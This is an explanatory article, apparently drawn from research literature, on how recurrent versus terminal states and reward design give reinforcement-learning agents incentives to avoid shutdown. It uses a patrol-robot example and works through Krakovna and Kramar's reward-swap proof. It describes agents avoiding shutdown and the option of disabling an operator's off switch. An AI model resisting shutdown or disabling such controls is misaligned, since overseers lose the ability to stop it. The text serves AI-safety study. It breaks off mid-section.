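# Recurrent states and shutdown avoidance in reinforcement learning

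## What are recurrent and terminal states?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, and a number called the reward scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. A recurrent state is a situation the agent can return to any number of times, such as a corner that a patrol robot passes on every round. A terminal state is one that ends the run, such as "game over" in a video game.

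Researchers usually model switching an agent off as a terminal state, which is why the difference between recurrent and terminal states has attracted attention. An agent can collect reward repeatedly in a recurrent state but may be rewarded only once for shutting down, so training can give it an unintended reason to keep running. This matters for AI safety because switching a system off is the obvious remedy when it misbehaves. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues from a set of theorems that this remedy might not work on an agent that is very good at maximising reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to agents that first face the choice to shut down after training.

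### States, actions and rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves to the next state. This move is called a transition. Transitions can be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives a state's reward when it arrives there, and the reward can be zero or negative.

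Six states are enough for a running example:

```
               stop           go
  (stays) OFF <------ START ------> L1 ----> L2
                                    ^        |
                                    |        v
                                    L4 <---- L3
```

For example, a patrol robot at its dock is in the state START, where it has two actions. "Stop" switches it off permanently. "Go" sends it to the first corner of a square route, and from then on it moves from corner to corner with no further choices.

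A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The robot has one policy that always stops, one that always goes, and any number that mix the two at random. To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards that follow from each, and they usually count later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The sum is the return. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$,

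$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The return G is the same from every step, so G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1 − γ). Making the agent more patient by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of this stream from 10 to 100, while a single immediate reward of 1 is still worth 1.

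Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when a run never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy adds that an agent with discount factor γ behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A discount factor is therefore a crude model of an agent that might stop at any moment, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to an expected life of about 100 steps.

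### Recurrence in a Markov chain

Under a fixed policy, the environment moves from state to state with set probabilities, which makes it a Markov chain. The word "recurrent" comes from the theory of these chains. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there eventually returns with probability 1, and transient if that probability is lower.

A state is recurrent if a Markov chain starting there is certain to return, and transient if it might never return. In the lecture notes *Section 9 Recurrence and transience*, Aldridge proves that a chain returns to a recurrent state infinitely often, but returns to a transient state only finitely many times, with an average of m/(1 − m) if the return probability is m. Even a return probability of 0.99 therefore gives only 99 returns on average.

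Under the policy that goes, all four corners of the robot's route are recurrent, since the robot passes each of them every fourth step. START is transient under every policy, because no arrow leads back to it. Aldridge also gives a shortcut for finite chains. When a group of states can all reach one another, every state in it is recurrent if the chain cannot leave the group, and transient if it can. The chance of leaving can be small. If we add a stop action at L3 and the policy takes it on one lap in a hundred, every corner becomes transient, even though the robot completes 99 more laps on average.

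A state that the chain never leaves, such as OFF, is absorbing. In the textbook section *11.2.5 Using the Law of Total Probability with Recursion*, Pishro-Nik classes absorbing states as recurrent and points out that they are the only states whose expected return time is exactly one step. The robot's corners have an expected return time of four steps. By this measure, OFF is the most recurrent state in the diagram, which complicates any contrast between recurrent states and shutdown.

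Whether the robot can return to a state also depends on how finely the designer defines the states. If the state includes battery wear, the robot can return to the same corner but never to the same state. Turner and colleagues, and Krakovna and Kramar, assume a finite number of states, so a run that goes on forever must revisit at least one of them.

### When the policy is still open

An agent's policy determines its Markov chain, so a state can be recurrent under one policy and transient under another. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) therefore defines a state as recurrent or transient "given a policy". Krakovna and Kramar want to compare the options open to an agent before it has settled on a policy, so they need a definition that depends only on the environment. They define a revisiting policy for a state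 as one that, started there, returns to that state with probability 1. A state is recurrent if it has at least one revisiting policy.

The same state can be recurrent under one definition and transient under the other. With the extra stop action at L3, the corners are recurrent under Krakovna and Kramar's definition no matter how often the robot stops, because a policy that never stops is available. Under the older definition, the corners are transient for any policy that sometimes stops.

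Most neural-network policies end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's scores into probabilities and never sets any of them to exactly zero. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that all policies that give every action some chance divide the states into recurrent and transient in the same way. For the robot with the stop action at L3, OFF is the only recurrent state under these policies, so every such policy eventually shuts down. Training can approach a policy that never stops, but it can't reach one.

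With discounting, this hardly matters. If the robot stops on one lap in a million, it runs for about a million laps, and at γ = 0.99 its return is almost the same as if it ran for ever. Without discounting (γ = 1), it can matter a lot. Lee and Ryu give an example in which the agent can either stay where it is for ever, for a total reward of 0, or take another action that leads to a total of −1. Any policy that gives the second action a positive probability, however small, has an expected total of −1, because the agent is certain to take that action eventually.

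Permanent shutdown can also violate an assumption used in some learning theory. Lee and colleagues obtain guarantees for an agent that learns from one unbroken run, assuming that the environment is "weakly communicating". This means that the agent can get from any state to any other within one set of states, and that any states outside the set are transient under every policy. An environment with an irreversible OFF state and some way of running forever breaks this assumption, because the agent cannot leave OFF and at least one other state is recurrent under some policy.

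### Terminal states and the reward they pay

Turner and colleagues call a state a 1-cycle if at least one action leads straight back to it, and terminal if every action does. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle that it can leave, whereas a terminal state is a 1-cycle with no exit. A terminal state is recurrent in the Markov chain sense because it is absorbing. It is also recurrent by Krakovna and Kramar's definition, because every policy is a revisiting policy for a state the agent can't leave. Contrasting "recurrent" with "terminal" states is therefore shorthand and not literally correct.

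What the shorthand stands for is a difference in payment. Turner and colleagues let a terminal state pay its reward at every step, for ever. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward of the shutdown state once, on the ground that the agent visits it only once. Murphy follows the usual textbook convention, in which a terminal state leads back to itself and pays nothing from then on. It helps to have two names: a self-looping terminal state pays at every step, and a pay-once terminal state pays on entry and never again. Measured from the step on which the agent arrives, the returns are:

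| Where the agent ends up | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| OFF, paying 1 on entry only | 1 | 1 |
| OFF, paying 1 at every step | 10 | 100 |
| The loop, paying 1 at every corner | 10 | 100 |

At these rewards, the robot has no reason to prefer the loop to shutdown if OFF is self-looping, but the loop is worth ten or a hundred times as much as shutdown if OFF gives its reward only once. The robot's preference depends on whether it can keep collecting reward after shutdown, which the modeller decides by choosing what reward OFF gives after the first step.

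Recurrent states give no reward in one important setting, the training of large language models by reinforcement learning. Lee and Ryu observe that recent work in this setting uses γ = 1 and gives a single reward at the end of each run. They prove that if total reward is finite under every policy, the reward at any recurrent state must be zero, because a fixed nonzero reward collected infinitely often would make the total infinite. The training reward therefore creates no rewarding loop like the robot's, and an argument that these models will avoid shutdown must rest on a different incentive, such as goals that the model picks up during training and that differ from the training reward.

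### Episodes and two kinds of shutdown

Researchers divide reinforcement-learning tasks into episodic and continuing ones. An episodic task ends when the agent enters a terminal state, and a new episode then begins from a fresh starting state. Games are the usual example. Murphy also gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the chatbot and the user. A continuing task has no natural end, and researchers often maximise its average reward per step instead of its total reward. One formula for the return can cover both cases if researchers treat a terminal state as one that leads back to itself and gives zero reward.

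In an episodic task, a terminal state is one that ends the episode. The agent may start another episode right away, as it does after losing a game of Pac-Man, but the return includes only rewards from the current episode, so later games don't count toward the agent's objective. Finishing a job, losing a game and being permanently shut down are therefore mathematically the same event, except for the rewards attached to them.

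The model also has to specify who triggers shutdown. In the setting that Krakovna and Kramar study, shutdown is one of the agent's own actions and always leads to the terminal state. The robot in START also has this action, so it only has to pick "go" to avoid shutdown.

Shutdown by other people is part of the environment's transitions. Suppose that at each step on the route an operator has a 5% chance of switching the robot off, whatever the robot does. No policy is then certain to return to any corner, so the corners are no longer recurrent, even under Krakovna and Kramar's generous definition. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 at every corner and 0 in OFF, the loop's value falls from 100 to about 17. Disabling the operator's switch would make the corners recurrent again and return the loop's value to 100, but the robot could do this only if the environment included such an action. That is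 a further assumption about the world, and disabling the switch is a different act from declining to press "stop".

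## Why can a state that is revisited outweigh one that is entered once?

An agent's return depends on each state's reward and on how often the agent visits that state. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward multiplied by its expected number of visits, with later visits counted for less. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) describes the "successor representation", a table of these expected visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying this table by the rewards gives the policy's value.

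A state with a small reward can therefore be worth more than one with a large reward, if the agent visits it often enough. Krakovna and Kramar use this in a three-step proof about shutdown. First, they show that some policy reaches a recurrent state and keeps returning to it. Second, they show that the discounted number of visits to that state grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Third, they show that once this number exceeds 1, swapping two rewards is enough to make an agent that would have shut down keep running instead. They assume that the shutdown state gives its reward only once and that no rewards are negative. The patrol robot at START faces the same choice, with OFF as the shutdown state.

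### A policy that arrives and keeps returning

According to Proposition 1, if an agent can reach a recurrent state from the point where it faces the choice, a single policy can both bring it to that state and keep bringing it back.

This needs a proof because the action under a policy depends only on the current state, so the agent can't follow one rule until it reaches a state and another afterwards. A revisiting policy only has to bring the agent back to a state once it is there, and may do anything elsewhere. For example, even the policy that always stops is a revisiting policy for the corner L3, because the robot's only choice is at START. Under that policy, a robot placed at L3 would circle forever, but one at START would never reach L3.

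Krakovna and Kramar combine two policies, one that reaches the target state and one that returns to it. They take the set of all states from which the returning policy is certain to reach the target. The combined policy follows the returning policy inside this set and the reaching policy outside it. An agent that starts at the target never leaves the set, because if it could reach a state from which the return was uncertain, its return from the target would be uncertain too. An agent that starts outside the set follows the reaching policy until it enters the set, at the latest when it arrives at the target. For the robot, the combined policy is "go".

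The proof has a gap because it assumes a policy that reaches the target with probability 1, whereas the proposition requires only that the target be reachable. If "go" takes the robot to L1 half the time, and otherwise into a ditch where it stays forever and collects nothing, L3 is still recurrent and reachable, but no policy reaches it with certainty. The proposition is false in this case unless "reachable" means "reachable with certainty". The later steps of the proof don't require that certainty, though, as the visit counts show.

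### How the visit count grows with patience

Let the agent make its choice at step 0, and let $s_t$ be its state at step $t$. The discounted visit count of a state $s$ is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_t = s)$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A visit at step 1 counts as 1, a visit at step 2 as γ, and a visit at step 3 as γ².

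Proposition 2 is that V goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. Raising γ increases the weight of every visit after the first step and lowers none, so the monotone convergence theorem allows the limit to be taken inside the sum. In the limit every visit has weight 1, so V becomes the expected number of visits, which is infinite for a recurrent state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives this property as an equivalent definition of recurrence.

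Krakovna and Kramar give no numerical example. The calculations for the robot from here on apply their definitions but are not in their paper. On the square route, the robot first reaches L3 at step 3 and then returns every four steps, so

$$V = \gamma^2 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^{10} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^4}$$

V passes 1 when γ² + γ⁴ = 1. This is a quadratic equation in γ² with the solution γ² ≈ 0.618, which gives γ ≈ 0.786. The other corners differ only in when the robot first gets there:

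| Corner | V | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | V exceeds 1 when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/(1 − γ⁴) | 1.3 | 2.9 | 25.4 | 0 |
| L2 | γ/(1 − γ⁴) | 0.92 | 2.6 | 25.1 | 0.724 |
| L3 | γ²/(1 − γ⁴) | 0.64 | 2.4 | 24.9 | 0.786 |
| L4 | γ³/(1 − γ⁴) | 0.45 | 2.1 | 24.6 | 0.819 |

The delay before the first visit matters a lot at γ = 0.7, where L1 counts for almost three times as much as L4, but it hardly matters at γ = 0.99.

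The last column shows that the agent doesn't have to be very patient on this small route. It needs more patience for states that are far away or rarely visited. For example, if the robot first reached a state after 100 steps and returned every 100 steps, V would exceed 1 only when γ is above about 0.993.

At γ = 0.99 the four counts add up to 100. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the geometric series to show that, in general, the discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). A policy can only change how this total is divided among the states. For a very patient agent, each state's part of the total is close to the long-run share of time the agent spends there, which is a quarter for each corner. Turner and colleagues call the full list of these shares the recurrent state distribution. When γ is near 1, dividing a state's share by 1 − γ gives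 a quick estimate of its V. A state that the robot visits every tenth step has a V of about 10 at γ = 0.99.

If the ditch is put back in the example and the robot has only a 50% chance of reaching the route, every visit count halves. V for L3 then passes 1 at γ ≈ 0.884 instead of 0.786. With a 1% chance, it still passes 1, at γ ≈ 0.9975, because the visit count grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and so does a hundredth of it. Krakovna and Kramar's proof of Proposition 1 requires certain arrival, but the visit count can exceed 1 without it if the agent is patient enough.

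An agent can do better with a lower chance of reaching a rewarding state if it would visit that state more often. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives an example in which one action always leads to a rewarding state that the agent revisits every second step. Another action leads with probability α to a rewarding state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to a dead end. As γ approaches 1, the average reward per step is 1/2 for the first action and α for the second, so the second is better whenever α is above 1/2.

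### Swapping the two rewards

Proposition 3 concerns a reward function under which shutting down is optimal. If V for a recurrent state is above 1, then swapping that state's reward with the shutdown state's, while leaving all other rewards unchanged, makes shutting down no longer optimal.

Write $r_{\text{off}}$ for the reward of the shutdown state and $r_{\text{rec}}$ for the reward of the recurrent state, both before the swap. Measured from step 1, shutting down is worth $r_{\text{off}}$, because the agent collects it once. Reaching and revisiting the recurrent state is worth at least $V r_{\text{rec}}$. Since shutting down was optimal, and V is above 1,

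$$r_{\text{off}} \;\geq\; V r_{\text{rec}} \;>\; r_{\text{rec}}$$

The shutdown state therefore had the larger of the two rewards. After the swap the recurrent state has it, and the agent can collect it repeatedly. Continuing is now worth at least $V r_{\text{off}}$, while shutting down is worth only $r_{\text{rec}}$, and

$$V r_{\text{off}} \;>\; r_{\text{off}} \;>\; r_{\text{rec}}$$

If γ = 0.99 and the rewards are 30 for OFF, 1 for L3 and 0 for the other corners, stopping is worth 30 and going is worth 24.9, so the robot should stop. If we swap the rewards for OFF and L3, stopping is worth 1 and going is worth 746.

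The proof uses the assumption that no reward is negative in two places. First, Krakovna and Kramar write the return from continuing as exactly V times the reward of the recurrent state (apart from a factor of γ that both options share). This leaves out the rewards the agent collects in other states along the way. If none of those rewards is negative, the return is at least this amount and the proof still holds. If negative rewards were allowed, a corner with a large negative reward could cancel out all the reward from L3. Second, the assumption ensures that multiplying a reward by a V above 1 doesn't make it smaller. The one trivial exception is when every state the agent can reach has zero reward, because shutting down then ties with every other option and the swap changes nothing.

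If V exceeds 1, the swap makes going the better choice for every reward function that favours shutdown, but below 1 it does so for only some of them. At γ = 0.7, for example, V for L3 is 0.64. Suppose OFF gives a reward of 1, L3 gives 0.5 and the other corners give 0. After the swap, going is worth 0.64 and stopping is worth 0.5, so going is better. If L3 gives 0.9 instead, going is still worth 0.64 after the swap, but stopping is worth 0.9, so stopping is better.

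The swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing, but many that favour continuing still do so after the swap. For example, suppose OFF gives a reward of 1 and L3 gives 2, with γ = 0.99 and no reward at the other corners. Continuing is worth 49.7 and shutting down is worth 1. After the swap, continuing is worth 24.9 and shutting down is worth 2, so the robot should still continue. Krakovna and Kramar use this imbalance in their Theorem 2, about the goals that a trained agent might have learned.

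The swap has held up well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the conclusion that Krakovna and Kramar draw, but restates the swap as a theorem and does not dispute it. Thorstad objects to the further assumption that training is as likely to produce one reward function of the pair as the other. The proposition concerns what would be optimal under each reward function and has no bearing on which one an agent ends up with.

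### What a risk of accident changes

Real robots break down, so suppose that every step after the first carries a 1% risk of an accident that permanently wrecks the robot, putting it in a separate terminal state with a reward of zero. No corner is then recurrent, even under Krakovna and Kramar's definition, just as in the case of the operator who might switch the robot off.

The three propositions, read literally, no longer apply to the robot, but the inequalities behind the swap still do, because they hold for any V above 1, with or without recurrence.

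To be at L3 on a given step, the robot must have avoided an accident on every step since L1. Each of those steps multiplies the probability of the visit by 0.99 and its discounted value by γ, so V is the same as for a safe robot with a discount factor of 0.99γ. For γ = 0.99 the combined factor is 0.9801, and V for L3 falls by about half, from 24.9 to about 12.4, which is still far more than the swap requires.

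The risk does cap V, because the robot can't expect more visits than its working life allows, however little it discounts future reward. As γ approaches 1, the combined factor approaches 0.99 and V approaches 24.9 instead of infinity. V falls to 1 when the combined factor falls to 0.786. At γ = 0.99 this takes a risk of about 21% per step, which gives the robot an average life of about five steps. At γ = 0.9 it takes a risk of about 13%. The argument therefore requires much less than strict recurrence, since it also holds for a state that the agent can expect to visit only a handful of times.

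These figures hold only if the wreck is a separate terminal state from OFF. If accidents led to OFF, a robot that crashed would also collect the shutdown reward, only later. The value of continuing would then include part of that reward, and V would need to exceed only about 0.5 (at γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk) for the swap to work.

Treating risk as extra discounting also assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher express this reservation about equating discounting with random termination in general, because a constant γ can misrepresent cases where the chance of termination depends on the state or the action. If L2 were a busy road and the other corners were safe, or if the robot could drive more carefully, one would have to calculate V from the actual risks on the route.

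### When shutdown goes on paying

The proof also depends on OFF being a terminal state that gives its reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, OFF loops back to itself, so a robot that stops spends all its remaining time there. OFF then has a visit count of 1/(1 − γ), which is the total across all states. No other state can have a higher count, so a V above 1 is no longer enough to outweigh OFF.

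Take a longer route on which one corner pays 0.9 and the rest pay nothing. The robot first reaches the paying corner at step 10 and returns every ten steps. OFF pays 1. At γ = 0.99, the corner has a V of about 9.6, and the two ways of modelling shutdown give these returns:

| OFF pays | Rewards | Return from stopping | Return from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Original (OFF 1, corner 0.9) | 100 | 8.6 |
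| At every step | Swapped (OFF 0.9, corner 1) | 90 | 9.6 |
| Once | Original (OFF 1, corner 0.9) | 1 | 8.6 |
| Once | Swapped (OFF 0.9, corner 1) | 0.9 | 9.6 |

If OFF gives its reward at every step, stopping is far better both before and after the swap, and raising γ doesn't make going better. When γ is near 1, the choice after the swap depends on the average reward per step, which is 0.9 in OFF and 0.1 on the route. If OFF gives its reward only once, going is better throughout.

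If OFF loops back to itself and the other states give no reward, then near γ = 1 the swap works only when the fraction of time the agent spends in the state is larger than the state's original reward divided by OFF's original reward. For a state visited every tenth step, the original reward must be less than a tenth of OFF's. A corner of the square route is visited every fourth step, so its original reward must be less than a quarter of OFF's.

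A 1-cycle, where the agent can choose to stay for ever, avoids this problem because its share can be 100%. If the robot could wait at L3 indefinitely, its discounted count of visits there would be γ²/(1 − γ), or 98 at γ = 0.99. With rewards of 1 for a self-looping OFF and 0.9 for L3, the robot should stop, for a discounted return of 100 rather than 88. With the rewards swapped, it should go to L3 and wait there, for a return of 98 rather than 90. L3's only remaining disadvantage is that the robot reaches it two steps later than it would reach OFF, which matters less as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown therefore concerns 1-cycles. Krakovna and Kramar can use any recurrent state, however rarely the agent visits it, because their shutdown state gives a reward only once.

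The more common convention is to give the final state's reward only once. Esterhuysen and Jonsson follow it, and so does *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022). Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe another way to implement it, by adding an extra state that follows the final one whatever the agent does. The robot would collect the reward for OFF once, then stay in the extra state for ever. The returns are the same only while the extra state's reward is zero. If a swap gave that state a positive reward, the robot would receive it at every step, just as it would in a self-looping OFF.

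The right model of shutdown depends on what the agent's reward represents. If the agent receives reward only while it is running, shutdown should yield reward at most once. If the reward represents a condition of the world, such as a building being locked, that condition can persist after the agent shuts down, so a self-looping state is the better model. Such an agent may lose nothing by shutting down once the building is locked.

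An algorithm's assumptions about what follows the end of an episode can change the behaviour it trains. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop that ended the episode. When the algorithm treated the stop as a terminal state, the policy learned to avoid interventions even though the reward for an intervention was always zero, and its success rate at the task collapsed. Ending the episode cut off all later rewards, and this alone outweighed the rest of the objective. The remedy was to treat the stop as a "truncation", in which the episode still ends but the algorithm includes the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had continued.

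## When does reward design make an agent prolong or end its run?

Repeated reward gives an agent a reason to keep running only if the reward is positive. If the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step, a longer run means a larger loss, so it has a reason to shut down rather than stay in a loop.

### The sign of the reward

Suppose the patrol robot has only two options. It can enter OFF, or it can drive onto a charging pad and idle there for ever. The pad is a 1-cycle, and at γ = 0.9 its discounted visit count is 10. The table gives the returns for two pairs of rewards, with each pair assigned both ways round:

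| Reward for OFF | Reward for the pad | Return from the pad | Return from OFF, paying once | Return from OFF, paying at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| −1 | −2 | −20 | −1 | −10 |
| −2 | −1 | −10 | −2 | −20 |

If OFF gives its reward only once, the robot should choose the pad when the rewards for the pad and OFF are 1 and 2, in either order, and shutdown when they are −1 and −2, in either order. If OFF gives its reward at every step, the robot should choose the option with the higher reward, so for each pair of rewards, one order leads it to keep running and the other leads it to shut down.

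The sign of the rewards determines the robot's best choice only when the two rewards are similar in size. With rewards of 1 and 30, the robot should stop if OFF gives the 30, because ten visits to the pad total only 10. Rewards of opposite sign favor stopping and continuing equally often, even if OFF gives its reward only once. With 1 and −1, the robot chooses whichever option gives 1.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, and this example shows that their conclusion depends on that assumption. When both rewards are negative, their swap has the opposite effect. If the robot prefers the pad, exchanging the two rewards makes it prefer OFF. This reversal is less reliable in a larger environment, where the agent can look for a loop with a small penalty. A second pad with a reward of −0.05 would be worth −0.5, which is better than entering OFF for −1.

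### Adding a constant to every reward

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. If a run ends after T steps and pays nothing afterwards, the constant adds only

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which depends on T. A positive constant therefore favours long runs, and a negative one favours short runs.

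In the second row of the table, OFF gives a reward of 2 and the pad gives 1. If OFF gives its reward only once, the pad is better, with a return of 10 against 2. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the returns to −20 for the pad and −1 for OFF, so the robot should now stop. Subtracting 0.9 is enough to make stopping better. Both rewards stay positive, at 1.1 for OFF and 0.1 for the pad, but the pad's discounted return is only 1.0. If OFF gives its reward at every step, subtracting 3 changes the returns from 20 for OFF and 10 for the pad to −10 and −20, so stopping is better by 10 before and after the subtraction.

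The reversal happens because, when shutdown gives only a one-time reward, later rewards stay at zero while all the others shift. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper models death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and shows that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If all rewards are non-negative and at least one action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to cause immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

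An agent that has to learn about its environment may respond less to such a shift. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, an idealised learner, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Most agents in practice, however, train over many episodes, and the training algorithm receives data on how each one ended.

A designer can add a constant to the reward at every step without changing the optimal policy, but only by compensating for it at the end of the run. The method comes from potential-based reward shaping, which gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential added on one step is subtracted on the next, so over a whole run the extra terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. This requires every terminal state to have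 a potential of zero, because no later step can subtract it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). A terminal state must have a potential of zero, so the step into it has to add c/(1 − γ), not c. This equals the value of receiving c at every step from that step onward. For c = −3 and γ = 0.9, it is −30. OFF is then worth 2 − 30 = −28 and the pad −20, so the pad is better by 8, as it was before the shift.

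Müller and Kudenko find that an earlier analysis of constant shifts omits this condition. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that reward shaping must treat absorbing states correctly to preserve the optimal policy in episodic tasks. It cites a 2017 result by Grześ that violating this condition changes the solution the agent learns.

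Even when the optimal policy stays the same, a shift can change what an agent learns in limited training. The compensation can add a large bonus or penalty to every step into a terminal state. According to Müller and Kudenko, this can make an agent early in training head for any ending it has found, or avoid all endings, including the goal.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) tests constant reward shifts on agents that learn to defend computer networks. It treats the optimal policy as unaffected by these shifts, which is correct as long as the agent can't change the length of an episode. Learning still depended on the sign and size of the rewards, the algorithm, and its settings. In a standard implementation of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, updates to the policy and to the value estimates share a single limit on their size. When the researchers gave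 each its own limit and retuned the settings, the sign of the reward was not the main factor in performance.

### Step penalties and alive bonuses

Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward at every step to make an agent finish its task quickly. This works if finishing the task is the only way to end the episode. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) trained agents in five small grid worlds with a reward of about −0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. The agents' only information about the task was that the penalties stopped when the episode ended.

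In an empty room whose only exit was the goal, the agents succeeded in 100% of test episodes. In a room where they first had to fetch a key and unlock a door, they succeeded in 25%, probably because they rarely found the exit by chance. In the other three worlds, agents could also end the episode without succeeding. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success, and the agents succeeded in 38% of episodes. In another, they had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed, and they never succeeded. In the third, touching lava ended the episode just as reaching the goal did, and they succeeded in 65%. With a constant reward of +0.69, agents failed in every test episode in all five worlds. These figures come from only three training runs per condition, with 20 test episodes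 each, but the difference between negative and positive rewards is far too large to be noise.

If a walking robot's reward consists mostly of penalties, for example for effort and hard impacts, falling over immediately can be the best policy, because a fall usually ends the episode and stops the penalties. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives this as the reason for adding a constant to the reward in simulated locomotion, 0.2 per step for a two-legged body and 0.05 for a four-legged one. Researchers call such a constant an alive bonus or survival bonus.

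Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker. The walker learned to fall forward when the bonus was too small and to stand still when it was too large. In a standard simulated humanoid task, the bonus is 5 per step, so a body that stands still for the full 1,000 steps collects almost 5,000. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that these bonuses led its algorithm to policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps in several bodies. Subtracting the bonus during training solved the problem. The paper describes standing still as a likely local optimum, meaning that better policies existed but small changes to the current one didn't lead to them. A robot may therefore stand still even when the reward function makes another behavior optimal.

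Ending an episode can also be a useful training signal. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy human movements, a fall ended the episode and the character received zero reward for the remaining time. This works as a penalty if the character would otherwise have collected positive rewards. Ending the episode early also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

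These methods are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training humanoid robots from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot had to match a commanded speed and avoid anything that would end the episode. With only the usual speed reward, it moved too cautiously to cross any obstacle. The researchers encouraged it to try by adding a bonus for moving forward at roughly the commanded speed, with a wide margin for error.

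### Bias in imitation learning

A designer who adds a step penalty knows its sign, but in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the reward's sign can come from a formula chosen for other reasons. Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Under both, the reward is zero after the episode ends.

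Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how the positive formula can make an agent loop. Their expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go from state 2 back to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. The backward move earns almost no reward because the expert never makes it, but the agent is rewarded twice for moving from state 1 to state 2. At γ = 0.99, this detour is worse than copying the expert only if the first move earns less than about 2% of the final move's reward. With the discriminator they consider, it earns about 63%.

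Jena and colleagues work out a similar case in which the agent never finishes. The agent gives up the reward R for its final move and collects R on every second step thereafter, starting one step later. Looping is better when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \geq 1$$

which is true for any γ above about 0.618. Most researchers use a γ far higher than that.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the bias separately from any learning about the expert by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward whatever it did. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations. This was roughly a third of the expert's score, but better than the score of an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score in such a task may therefore reflect the survival bias rather than successful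 imitation. The same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, in tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible.

To fix this, they stopped assuming that the reward after the end is zero. They added an absorbing state after every ending, and the discriminator learned a reward for it from both the expert's runs and the agent's. In effect, this replaces a terminal state that gives its reward once with one that loops back to itself and has a learned reward. With this change, the robot arm learned its tasks quickly.

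Jena and colleagues found a weakness in this remedy. If every ending leads to the same absorbing state, a high reward for that state makes wrong exits attractive too. They compared the main options in their five grid worlds, this time with a trained discriminator:

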